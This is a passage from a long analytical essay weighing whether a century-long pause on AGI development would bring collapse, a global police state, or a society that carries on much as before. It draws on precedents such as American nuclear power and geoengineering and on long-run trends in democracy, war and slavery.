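Another person in the same exchange thought a collapse within decades was improbable, and suspected that people who hope superintelligence will make them immortal use the scenario to make a selfish wish sound altruistic. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect how likely a collapse is. The improbability of a collapse is a better reply, at least for short pauses. If the chance of a worldwide collapse were 0.2% a year (an invented figure), the chance of one interrupting a pause would be 1% for a five-year pause and 18% for a hundred-year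 pause.

### The evidence for a slide

In 2023 Alexander supported his list of slow problems with six links. A reader who followed them found hardly anything that pointed to collapse:

- The first was about technological progress slowing down, which is not the same as going backwards.
- The second was about cost disease, in which services such as teaching become more expensive as other industries become more productive. This has accompanied two centuries of rapid growth. Another reader added that it is a result of growth, since it appears whenever some industries improve faster than others.
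- The third was a blog post about how some definitions of democracy are totalitarian in principle. It contained no argument that totalitarianism was becoming more likely.
- The fourth was about Americans who want to shut down dissent. But people have rarely been free to say what they like in the past 200 years, and growth continued anyway, even in the Soviet Union and in China after the early 1980s.
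- The fifth was an abstract discussion of whether governments would adopt better policies if successful ones gained power and failures lost it. It did not try to show that bad but popular ideas would make civilisation regress.
- The sixth was Alexander's own *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), in which he had argued that falling birth rates and dysgenics were real but slow, and nowhere near apocalyptic by 2100.

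The reader thought this was a very weak reason to expect two centuries of progress to reverse for lack of a single technology, and considered it irresponsible for someone as influential as Alexander to suggest otherwise.

The rebuttal is mostly right about the links. Alexander could answer that he was predicting a combination of problems, and that several mild ones might feed on each other. For example, when an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, so politics might become more bitter and governments might make worse decisions about science and trade, which would keep growth low. But he did not describe such a chain, and a forecast above 50% needs one. His 2022 post gives some support for the first step, since it guessed that science would become about ten times slower each century unless the number of researchers kept rising. That would be stagnation rather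 than decline, though, and he was not alarmed by it at the time.

Heninger accepts that the problems Alexander describes are real, but thinks none of them carries anywhere near a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century. Another sceptic thinks that companies have become dramatically better at achieving their aims over the past 30 years and that most governments have become more effective. This sceptic suspects that grim news makes people anxious, and asks pessimists to name something measurable that is getting worse.

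These replies barely address bioweapons, which Alexander thought were the most likely way for the world to end. Heninger does say that biosecurity experts seem to be having more success than AI safety researchers. The link-by-link rebuttal also uses economic growth as its main measure of decline, and growth is a poor measure of readiness for AGI. The Soviet economy grew for decades under a government that, as Heninger notes, signed treaties against developing biological weapons and then went on developing them. A world of growing economies run by governments like that would be a bad place to build AGI.

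New technology could also make bad periods last longer than they used to. The pessimist in the 2019 discussion of cultural revolutions argued that technologies arriving during a long wait might stop upheavals from passing as earlier ones did. One reader of *Muddling Along* expects cheap chips to let governments police large areas with autonomous drones within 10 to 20 years. If that ended the threat of an uprising, it would remove a check on rulers that has always existed. A pause that left existing AI in use might do little to prevent this, and two centuries of growth figures don't show whether it will happen.

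### Why the pessimism appeared when it did

Another of Heninger's readers found the timing of these forecasts suspicious. This reader argued that five years earlier, the people now predicting a grim century without AGI could hardly have expected AGI within 30 years, and must have thought there was a good chance it would take more than 70. Yet they had not described that wait as a grave danger, even though Britain had already voted for Brexit, Donald Trump had already won an election, and the climate and the lack of preparation for a pandemic looked about as bad as they did in 2023.

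The reader's explanation is that as AGI came to seem close, people felt both afraid and excited, and those who cared most about the long-term future made sense of their excitement by deciding that a world without AGI would be even more dangerous. The reader admitted to feeling some of the same pull. They also allowed that MacAskill's 2022 book might have changed people's minds, since by their account it estimated a 30% chance of stagnation and collapse this century.

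The charge does not fit two of the people Heninger quoted, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett. They feared the world government or police state that a lasting ban might require, and they had no reason to raise that fear before anyone proposed a ban.

Alexander has a partial defence. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a year before the pause debate, he gave only a 5–10% chance that the world would reach 2100 without either AI or genetic engineering transforming it, and said he did not intend to think much about such an unlikely case. A ban on AI would make that case the main one, so it made sense to think about it in 2023. But he did consider some of these trends in the earlier post, and was fairly relaxed about them. A year later he included the same trends in a forecast of more than 50%, without explaining why they now looked so much worse.

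### If a collapse is credible, so is a ban

Barnett had argued in the debate that a pause with no end date would eventually need a global police state. He put the chance at 10% to 50% that legal restrictions with no fixed end would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, because countries usually refuse to sign global treaties or the treaties don't work. Barnett replied that Alexander's own prediction, in which totalitarianism, mob rule and falling fertility impoverish the world, was not much less crazy than a prediction that governments would try to ban AI everywhere and do it badly, so he saw little sense in taking one seriously and dismissing the other.

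Alexander's published answer deals only with the ban. He wrote that governments can effectively ban things just by making them annoying, and had already given house building in California as an example. So he could not rule out an accidental pause of several decades. He thought regulation might slow chips and algorithms so much that civilisation loses its ability to advance technology before AI becomes easy to train on a laptop. He found this surprising but more likely than a global police state. He gave no further reason to expect the decline, so Barnett's point stands. Nobody has good grounds for a confident number, whether 50% or 1%, though this doesn't show that decline is unlikely.

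In Alexander's accidental pause, decline is part of the reason that AI never arrives. One commenter on *Muddling Along* warned against confusing such a world with one that gave up AI by choice. Of the possible futures with no AGI in 2126, a large share may lack it because a war or a plague destroyed the laboratories. The disaster, rather than a pause, would have made those futures grim. A pause should be judged by what would follow if governments deliberately stopped, and governments able to agree on that would probably be more competent than most. Alexander's phrase "if we never get AI" covers both kinds of future, which may make his forecast look more relevant to a deliberate pause than it is.

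On Alexander's 2026 figures, war and disease alone could rule out a hundred-year pause. Even without social collapse, the combined risk from bioweapons and nuclear war comes to about 29% over a century, more than his 20% for AI. Institutional decay would make things worse mainly by making a war or a released pathogen more likely, or by leaving the pause to people who might abandon it in a panic.

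## The case that society would carry on much as before

Jeffrey Heninger thinks that if governments stopped AI, the most likely result would be a rather boring future in which regulation stifles one field and the rest of society continues. People would keep making scientific, economic and political progress, with the usual difficulty, and in a hundred years the typical person would be much wealthier than the typical person is today. He grants that political and social trends in most countries look bad over the past decade, but he says they look wonderful over the past century, and he thinks a forecast should take both into account.

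Heninger's essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* starts with a thought experiment. Suppose you told somebody in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. Nuclear was supposed to be the power of the future, so they might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian police state was coming. None of these happened. He thinks people who expect a halt to AI to end in death or dystopia are making the same mistake. The technology seems so important to them that they assume only something dramatic could stop it.

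### American nuclear power after 1978

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Plants already under construction in 1978 kept opening for years, but companies started almost no new ones. Of those later projects, only two reactors have been finished, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction began in 2013.

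*Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's nuclear case study for AI Impacts, describes how local protests in the early 1960s grew into national organisations, which never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics. No law banned new plants, but regulators stopped them by adding safety rules, and sometimes changed the rules while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much.

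Heninger estimates that under better rules, nuclear power could have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power. Switching a fifth of US electricity supply from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. It would also prevent roughly 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution, or about 2,000 if nuclear replaced natural gas instead. Missing out on these benefits was a large loss, but the American economy still roughly tripled in size between 1978 and 2023.

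Regulation may not fully explain why Americans gave up on nuclear power. *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that it never got much cheaper, while solar power and batteries improved enormously after 1980. If so, Americans gave up a technology that was already losing to its rivals, which may be easier than giving up AGI. But South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, according to AI Impacts, so rules and management must explain some of the difference.

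The American restrictions also did not stop other countries from building reactors. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India are each building more than ten reactors. Heninger replies that American regulation seems to have slowed nuclear research everywhere. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, is based on one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, it usually does not move abroad. Other countries can copy an existing technology much more easily than they can invent one. This is encouraging for a ban on AGI, which nobody has built yet. But AI has strong clusters in both California and China, so a ban would have to restrict both.

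Nuclear power is good evidence that a society can do without an important technology for 45 years, but weaker evidence that it gets better at handling the technology in the meantime. The Vogtle reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget, partly because so few people in the United States still knew how to build a reactor. If AI followed the same pattern, life in 2126 could be pleasant, but society would be no readier for AGI than it is now.

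### Geoengineering, challenge trials and gene editing

Heninger's other main example is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. In his study of geoengineering, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), he puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Until 2006 even publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. But outdoor experiments remained off limits. Researchers had attempted two since 2010, and opposition from environmental groups and many climate scientists helped prevent both. Harvard's project later closed, as Scientific American reported.

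The restraint has weakened since Heninger wrote. It rested mainly on scientists' disapproval, and it began to give way once some of them changed their minds. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, describes a once-marginal idea becoming more visible and contested, with growing investment. A start-up called Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers, according to Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. In November, Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) covered a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Still, nobody has yet cooled the planet, and research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) finds that rogue actors are unlikely to take control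 of the climate.

It is also unclear how tempting geoengineering ever was. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of Heninger's case studies, notes that the total value at stake was enormous but that nobody knows who could have captured it. The actual incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A cooler planet benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing, whereas an AI company can charge its customers. Someone able to build AGI would therefore probably have a much stronger incentive to go ahead than someone able to cool the planet.

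Medicine supplies two more precedents. In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, so they can learn much faster whether the vaccine works. Heninger says regulators have made such trials almost non-existent. Researchers in Britain did infect 36 volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021, but by then the first vaccines were already in use. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Heninger says these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West; looser rules abroad had not drawn the leading researchers away.

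The restraint on editing the genes of human embryos has held with one known exception. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Ordinary criminal law was enough to punish him, in a country that competes with the West in most other technologies. But the ban could survive this violation because the direct effects fell on a few children. If one laboratory broke a ban on AGI, the results might affect everyone, and the courts that would punish those responsible might not survive.

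### Fifty years, a hundred and a thousand

Heninger says most of his evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, which makes it useful for thinking about a 100-year pause but much less useful for a 1,000-year one. Some of the precedents are less than 50 years old. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance to nuclear power from 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country, and the resistance to geoengineering from 1974 or 2006.

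A rough statistical rule shows why it matters so much how long a pause is meant to last. If you come across something at a random point in its life and it has already lasted 50 years, it has about an even chance of lasting another 50, but only a one in 20 chance of reaching 1,000. These odds are probably too high for a new pause, which would still have to survive its first 50 years. Heninger also looked for restraints that held, so his list leaves out many that failed early.

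He thinks that to last for centuries, an institution must both survive for a generation and convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. If it fails to convince them, its power makes little difference, because even a police state cannot maintain itself once its own elite stops believing in it. This is his admittedly oversimplified account of what happened to the Soviet Union. He therefore expects an institution with less force and more public support to have a better chance of lasting 1,000 years.

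Suppose each generation lasts 25 years and has a 95% chance of persuading the next to keep the pause. The pause would then have about an 81% chance of lasting a century and about a 13% chance of lasting a millennium. Persuasion may also get harder with time, because the people who were frightened by AI in the 2020s will be dead, and their great-grandchildren will have grown up with AI that never did anything terrible.

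Heninger's model assumes that rulers need people to carry out their orders. If cheap drones could do most of the policing, as one of his readers expects, a regime might need far fewer people to believe in it than the Soviet Union did. That would make a harsh pause easier to sustain, but also harder to end.

### Alcohol, drugs, file sharing and silk

Another reader complained that Heninger's list contained only successes. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Governments have put enormous effort into suppressing illegal drugs, but people still buy them in huge amounts. Illegal file sharing continues. China failed to keep silk production to itself. The reader argued that these efforts failed because people can make or do all of these things undetected and with limited resources, which is not true of nuclear power.

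AI currently looks more like nuclear power than file sharing, because training the most advanced systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. That may change as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. A finished model is also a file, so if one were stolen, copies could spread around the world in a day.

Two of the counterexamples are less discouraging than they seem. China's silk secret eventually got out when smugglers brought silkworm eggs to the Byzantine Empire around 552, but by then it had held for many centuries. The reader noted that file sharing has declined from its peak because better legal marketplaces appeared. A pause that left existing AI in use would likewise give most people a very good legal product, and few of them would have reason to look for an illegal one. Governments and criminals still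 would, because they would gain most from having something better than everyone else.

A third reader argued that AI would be harder to give up than nuclear power because it pays off sooner. A nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build and longer to recover its costs, while a company can train an AI and start selling it within a year. Heninger answered that governments did not seem to believe that AI would transform their economies. Britain's main strategy document at the time mentioned AI 15 times, "nuclear" 43 times and "cyber" 45 times. He also argued that policymakers could not know that AGI would deliver what its promoters promised, since they hear such promises about many technologies. That answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because AI now writes most of the code at the companies that make it.

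### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Heninger's precedents involved no world government, but Matthew Barnett argues that a lasting ban on AI would need a global police state, partly because a country could gain so much by cheating. Tax havens survive even though most governments would like to be rid of them, because a small country can do well by undercutting the others. The temptation would be far greater with advanced AI, since a country that alone developed it might be richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Falling costs would also bring AGI within reach of more and more people. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers and, to stop researchers from sharing better methods, suppress what most people regard as free speech. Barnett thinks a ban probably couldn't last more than a few decades without all this, though he says he is uncertain.

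He also expects the damage to outlast the ban. Germany has been reunited since 1990, yet East Germans still vote quite differently from West Germans. A world that spent a century under surveillance might keep its habits of distrust and obedience after AGI development resumed, and those habits would be a bad starting point for deciding who controls AGI.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose doubts that governments could ever establish a global pause. If they did, she thinks the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. In a discussion of her essay, she put that risk at 30–40% if the pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from AI misalignment at 1–2%.

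With those numbers, a pause is obviously a bad idea. Scott Alexander puts the AI risk at 20%, and a pause would still look bad to someone who combined that figure with her estimate of tyranny, because it would create a larger danger than the one it removed. Someone who put the AI risk at 50% could accept a 35% risk of tyranny, but only if the pause brought the AI risk below about 23%. These comparisons assume that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Barnett, however, accepts that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that it is.

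Heninger replies that governments can enforce a ban with the powers they already have. They can prosecute people based on where they live as well as where they work, and American law can apply to people working abroad. The United States tried the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried even though he and his business had moved to the Bahamas. Heninger also expects training methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent go elsewhere. He is probably right, but if the computing needed to train a given AI fell at even a tenth of its recent rate, it would still fall almost 60,000-fold over a century.

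David Manheim, a policy researcher in the same debate as Barnett and Belrose, thought that most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims, and that none had led to global tyranny. He argued that international cooperation has kept nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and that governments have successfully banned human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals.

Alexander, who doubts that such a treaty would work, adds in *Pause For Thought* that people who dislike AI might vote for a ban but would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. He compared an AI ban to California's restrictions on building houses, which needed no police state. Barnett replied that when the Supreme Court upheld zoning laws in 1926, opponents worried about an intrusive expansion of government power, and he thinks that expansion happened. He added that an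 AI ban, unlike a housing ban, can't tolerate exceptions, because banning AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train it in Switzerland.

Alexander's answer should reassure people who fear tyranny, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a hundred-year pause, because he predicts that the pause will collapse. If a pause did last a century, it might be because AGI turned out to be so difficult that light enforcement was enough, or because enforcement became severe. Alexander thinks governments might overreact and move towards a police state if AI did something terrible, such as launching nuclear weapons. Such a disaster is also one of the likelier ways a strict worldwide ban would come about.

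The two sides are closer on shorter pauses. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that steadily tightening regulation within existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, but that a 1,000-year pause would require something more dramatic. So they mostly disagree about what happens after the first 50 years, where both have weaker evidence because Heninger has few precedents for so long a period and Barnett's projections are more likely to be wrong that far ahead.

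### How a pause might change society

A pause could also change the trends people use to predict its effects. Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways a pause might backfire, several of which would damage society at large. Bostrom suggests that a pause could cause a recession and general pessimism about the future. People would then see the world more as a fight over fixed resources, and conflict and tribalism would grow.

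The recession itself would probably matter little after a hundred years. American output recovered from the Great Depression in less than a decade, but the Depression also helped bring Hitler to power, which did far more lasting harm than the lost output. One critic of Bostrom's list points out that the world prospered without AI and that the economy is far from dependent on AGI. This is a reasonable reply to the idea of permanent hardship, but it is less convincing about the first few years. Investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of much better AI could lose a lot of money at once, even if people kept using the old systems.

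Bostrom also fears that governments will create a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause, making the world more totalitarian. He thinks this risk depends on the kind of pause. If the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, nobody needs to enforce anything, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium, especially one that exempts military projects, increases the risk that leaders will use their powers against their own political system. A worldwide prohibition with good inspections might avoid that problem, but its enforcers could eventually become a danger themselves. A hundred-year pause would almost certainly have to be this last kind.

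Polarisation could do damage even if nobody gained new powers. Bostrom thinks some campaigners might turn to extremism or violence, and that attitudes to AI might become so divided that institutions could no longer pass sensible, flexible safety rules. Belrose thinks the question of when and how to end a pause would become a culture war with almost no connection to the state of safety research, and that participating countries might come into conflict over it. Alexander is nervous about the us-versus-them feeling that the strongest forms of activism provoke, although by June 2026 he had come to support most additional campaigning for a pause.

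The history of nuclear power suggests that this worry is justified. Germany began closing its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation from that accident. According to AI Impacts, shutting down half of Germany's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion a year. In Italy, 94% of voters rejected new reactors in a 2011 referendum, 24 years after an earlier vote against nuclear power. German and Italian society did carry on much as before. But decades of argument did not lead people to weigh the harms and benefits calmly, and there is no obvious reason to expect better from a debate about AGI.

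### Whether a world that paused would be safer anyway

Supporters of a long pause can answer many of these worries by arguing that a world able to maintain one would probably also be good at preventing wars and pandemics. If they are right, estimates of the background risk during a pause should be based on an unusually competent world.

This is a claim about which worlds pause, and it doesn't follow that pausing would make any particular world more competent. Suppose half of all possible worlds are capable, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, and half are incompetent, with a risk of 0.5%. Over a century, the capable worlds have about a 90% chance of survival and the incompetent ones about 61%, for an average of roughly 76%. Now suppose 30% of the capable worlds agree to a serious pause but only 3% of the incompetent ones do. Ten of every eleven pausing worlds are then capable, and the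 pausing worlds as a group have an 88% average chance of surviving the other dangers. A pause appears to improve the odds by 12 percentage points, even though it has no effect on those dangers in this example.

Alexander accounts for a similar effect in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If such a pause removed the danger from AI, his 20% estimate of doom should fall to 12%. He keeps it close to 20%, partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer. Slow progress and frightening accidents would both make a pause more likely and give alignment research a better chance of succeeding.

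Competence at one task is also weak evidence of competence at another. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Ten years later many of them signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which did little to slow global emissions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty largely worked, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads then roughly doubled, to about 70,000 in 1986.

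A pause might still make the world somewhat more competent. Inspectors would gain experience, officials in rival countries would get to know each other, and governments might reuse the same methods to control dangerous biology. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may have made it easier to negotiate later treaties that limited the spread of nuclear weapons and the number of missiles. Nobody knows how large such an effect would be over a century.

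The selection argument is probably weaker for someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause. Campaigning makes no difference in a world competent enough to pause anyway, or in one too incompetent ever to pause. It matters where the decision is close, and a world that only just agrees to pause is probably less competent than most worlds that pause. If it agreed in a panic after an accident, its governments may be no better than today's at preventing a war.

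## Whether democracy, peace and moral change are lasting trends

Anyone who uses past trends to forecast the next century has to decide how far back to look. Most of the evidence for delaying advanced AI by a century comes from the last two hundred years, which is only twice as long as the forecast period. Some of the gains made in that time have also lasted much better than others.

### Two centuries of democracy and twenty years of decline

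For about five thousand years after the first states appeared, nearly all states were dictatorships. In 1800 hardly any country let most of its adults choose who ruled them. Democracy spread over the next two centuries, but with setbacks. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in 1922 and only 12 in 1942. Democracy then recovered, and after Portugal's revolution in 1974 it reached most of southern Europe and Latin America and much of the former communist bloc.

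Democracy is now in retreat. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest yearly survey from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which scores countries from 0 to 1 using the judgements of thousands of experts. The scores cover elections, free speech, and whether courts and legislatures can restrain the government. The average country's score has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak and is back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average has fallen 30% since 2003 and is back at about its 1978 level. Weighted by economic output, it has fallen 36% since 2000 and is the lowest in more than fifty years.

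Half the world's people lived in autocracies in 2005, and 74% do now. Most of that rise comes from India, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population and has gone from democracy to autocracy on this index. Expert ratings are also partly subjective, and experts who read alarming news may mark countries down. Still, the decline is broad. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 becoming more democratic. The United States has fallen back to its 1965 score, largely because Congress restrains the president much less than it used to, although American elections have barely changed so far.

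Twenty years of decline don't show that a two-hundred-year trend is over. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, thinks the current wave of decline is slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent, according to the Russian-politics outlet Re: Russia. Democracy's recovery after 1942 also supports the view that the long-run trend will resume. But democracy recovered partly because the Allies won a world war and then oversaw new constitutions in West Germany and Japan. That would be hard to repeat if the most powerful democracy were among the countries becoming less democratic.

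### Whether democracy is a fad

Democracy itself could turn out to be a fad. One forecaster points out that other social trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed. Some small states in ancient Greece came close to being proper democracies for about that long. Witch-hunting took off in Europe around 1500, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth century. Other trends have lasted much longer. The spread of Christianity and Islam has not reversed, Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and states show no sign of disappearing.

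The forecaster put the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. A reader objected that the examples show that such trends can reverse but not how often they do, and preferred odds closer to 50/50 until someone had counted. The forecaster liked the idea of a database of past trends. For the late Roman Empire, it would include the rise of Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which did not. Such a database would still be biased. Historians are less likely to notice short-lived trends in distant periods, so old trends would look more durable than they were.

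A rough rule for estimating how long something will last, which assumes we are observing it at a random point in its life, gives similar odds. If democracy has been common for 200 years, the rule gives it about a 95% chance of lasting another ten years, 67% of lasting another hundred, and 17% of lasting another thousand. So the same trend can be likely to last through a short pause but unlikely to last through a very long one. However, the rule ignores what is known about why democracy spread, which could raise or lower the odds.

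One popular explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a farming society, the rich own land and fear that voters will divide it up. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. The owners also need educated workers, so they benefit from the taxes that pay for schools. Industrial elites therefore have less reason to fear elections than landowners did. Refusing to hold elections is also riskier for them, because city workers can easily form crowds and strike, and governments that rely on mass armies need people to accept conscription.

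Full automation would remove most of these reasons. Once machines did nearly all the work, strikes would not hurt the rich, and machines could also put down protests. Most people would depend on welfare payments and might vote for radical redistribution, so the rich would have more to lose from elections. On this theory, democracy flourishes in the period between industrialisation and full automation.

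A long pause would keep society in the valley for longer, but democracy might not cope any better when AGI came unless people used the time to find another basis for it, such as wide ownership of the machines. Existing AI could also shrink the valley during the pause, since people could spend a century building it into robots. The theory also leaves a lot out. India, for example, was a poor farming country when it became a democracy, and the forecaster who relies on the theory admits that such explanations are very hard to confirm.

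### Whether war has declined or the world has been lucky

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined and that this may be "the most peaceable era in our species' existence" (quoted in Spagat 2017, *Pinker versus Taleb*). Part of his evidence is the "long peace", the near-absence of wars between great powers and between rich countries since 1945. Several statisticians replied that chance could produce a similar period of peace.

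Luck is hard to rule out because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that people's heights varied as much as the sizes of wars. If the average American were still the same height, 180 million Americans would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

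*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses data on 565 conflicts since the first century AD that each killed more than 3,000 people. It finds that large wars arrived at random over the last 500 years, where the records are better, with no trend. It also finds that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, because history contains too few of the very largest wars that could happen. The corrected average was about two to three times the historical one, depending on the minimum size of war included. Removing or changing many of the entries made little difference to the results.

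Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that conflicts killing at least 10 million people occur 136 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, any given 70-year period has about a 60% chance of passing without one. The 70 years of peace that impressed Pinker would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk of such wars had not fallen.

Clauset used narrower data, the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with more than about 26,600 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every six years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every thirteen years. To test whether chance could explain the drop, he kept the dates of the wars but gave each a death toll drawn at random from the whole record. A stretch at least as quiet as the one after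 1940 appeared in 62% of these simulated histories.

He then asked how long the peace would have to continue before luck became an unlikely explanation. If a large war broke out every thirteen years, the peace would have to last about a century after 2003. Even with no large wars, it would take only a few decades less. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years, and said that a richer model that included who was fighting and why might need less time. By the first estimate, a hundred-year pause starting today would be about three-quarters over before his test could confirm that large wars had become rarer.

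This is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. The rate of large wars has halved since 1940, but a test that needs more than 160 years to detect a halving will usually miss a real one in the shorter time since then. Clauset says only that any change can't have been dramatic.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, did find shifts in the pattern of battle deaths, without deciding in advance how many there should be. They first tested the available methods on artificial data with one known shift, and most did not find exactly one. When they applied the better methods to the real record, they found shifts around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The world wars fall between 1910 and 1950, so the long peace plausibly does differ from what came before. But if the pattern has shifted four times in less than two centuries, it will probably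 shift again during a hundred-year pause, and nobody knows in which direction.

The dispute is partly about whether to divide war deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that wars did not become more severe between 1816 and 2007 even though population grew strongly, so a typical person's risk fell. Clauset objects to adjusting for population because doubling Canada's population would not make a war in Yemen any deadlier. The most important question for an agreement to pause AI is whether the great powers fight each other at all, and a falling death rate per person doesn't settle it.

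In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to Taleb, Pinker wrote that the long peace describes the past and that he had never offered it as a forecast. He still thinks luck is an unlikely explanation, because conscription and military spending as a share of output also fell, and rich countries no longer plan for war with each other. He also accepts that war could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. Later events have weakened some of his evidence. He wrote that territorial conquest had all but vanished, and that a war between France and Germany or a Russian invasion of Europe was less likely than in earlier times. France and Germany are still at peace, but Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

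The latest figures on armed conflict are bad. Uppsala University's conflict data summary, *UCDP* (2026), counts 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) puts the 2024 total at 188,000. Attacks on civilians account for the whole increase. They killed 76,500 people, up from 14,200, mainly because of Sudan, according to PRIO's *Conflict trends*.

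Even so, organised violence killed about three in every 100,000 people in 2025, compared with roughly 500 in every 100,000 each year during the Second World War, by Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate. The number of wars between states is therefore more worrying for a long pause than the number of deaths, because a pause would depend on rival states keeping an agreement.

### Slavery came back once before

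Pinker argues that customs such as slavery follow very different statistics from war, and that nobody expects a sudden, massive return of slave auctions. This seems right over a few years, so moral gains may last longer than peace. One ruler can start a war quickly, but to restore slavery a government would have to rewrite its laws and persuade or frighten millions of people into accepting it.

The record over several centuries is less comforting. The Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England in 1086, recorded about one person in ten as a slave. Slavery in England had nearly died out by 1200, yet by the eighteenth century British merchants were among the largest slave traders in the world. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. In the 1940s Germany, which had some of the best universities in Europe, used millions of foreigners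 as forced labourers.

Historians disagree about whether the final abolition was bound to happen. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies had become less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Britain banned it in 1807. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the British movement to particular circumstances, including a crisis of confidence around the loss of the American colonies, when opposing slavery became a way to show that Britain deserved its power. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that abolition was much less inevitable than it now seems.

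The best evidence that moral progress is inevitable is that nearly every country eventually abolished slavery, including Brazil in 1888, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. But these decisions were not independent. Britain spent decades using its navy and treaties to push other countries to give up the slave trade, and later governments also faced pressure from abroad. Close to two hundred countries made the change, but there may have been only a handful of separate causes. If one unusual campaign caused much of the change, a century-long pause would not reliably produce another like it.

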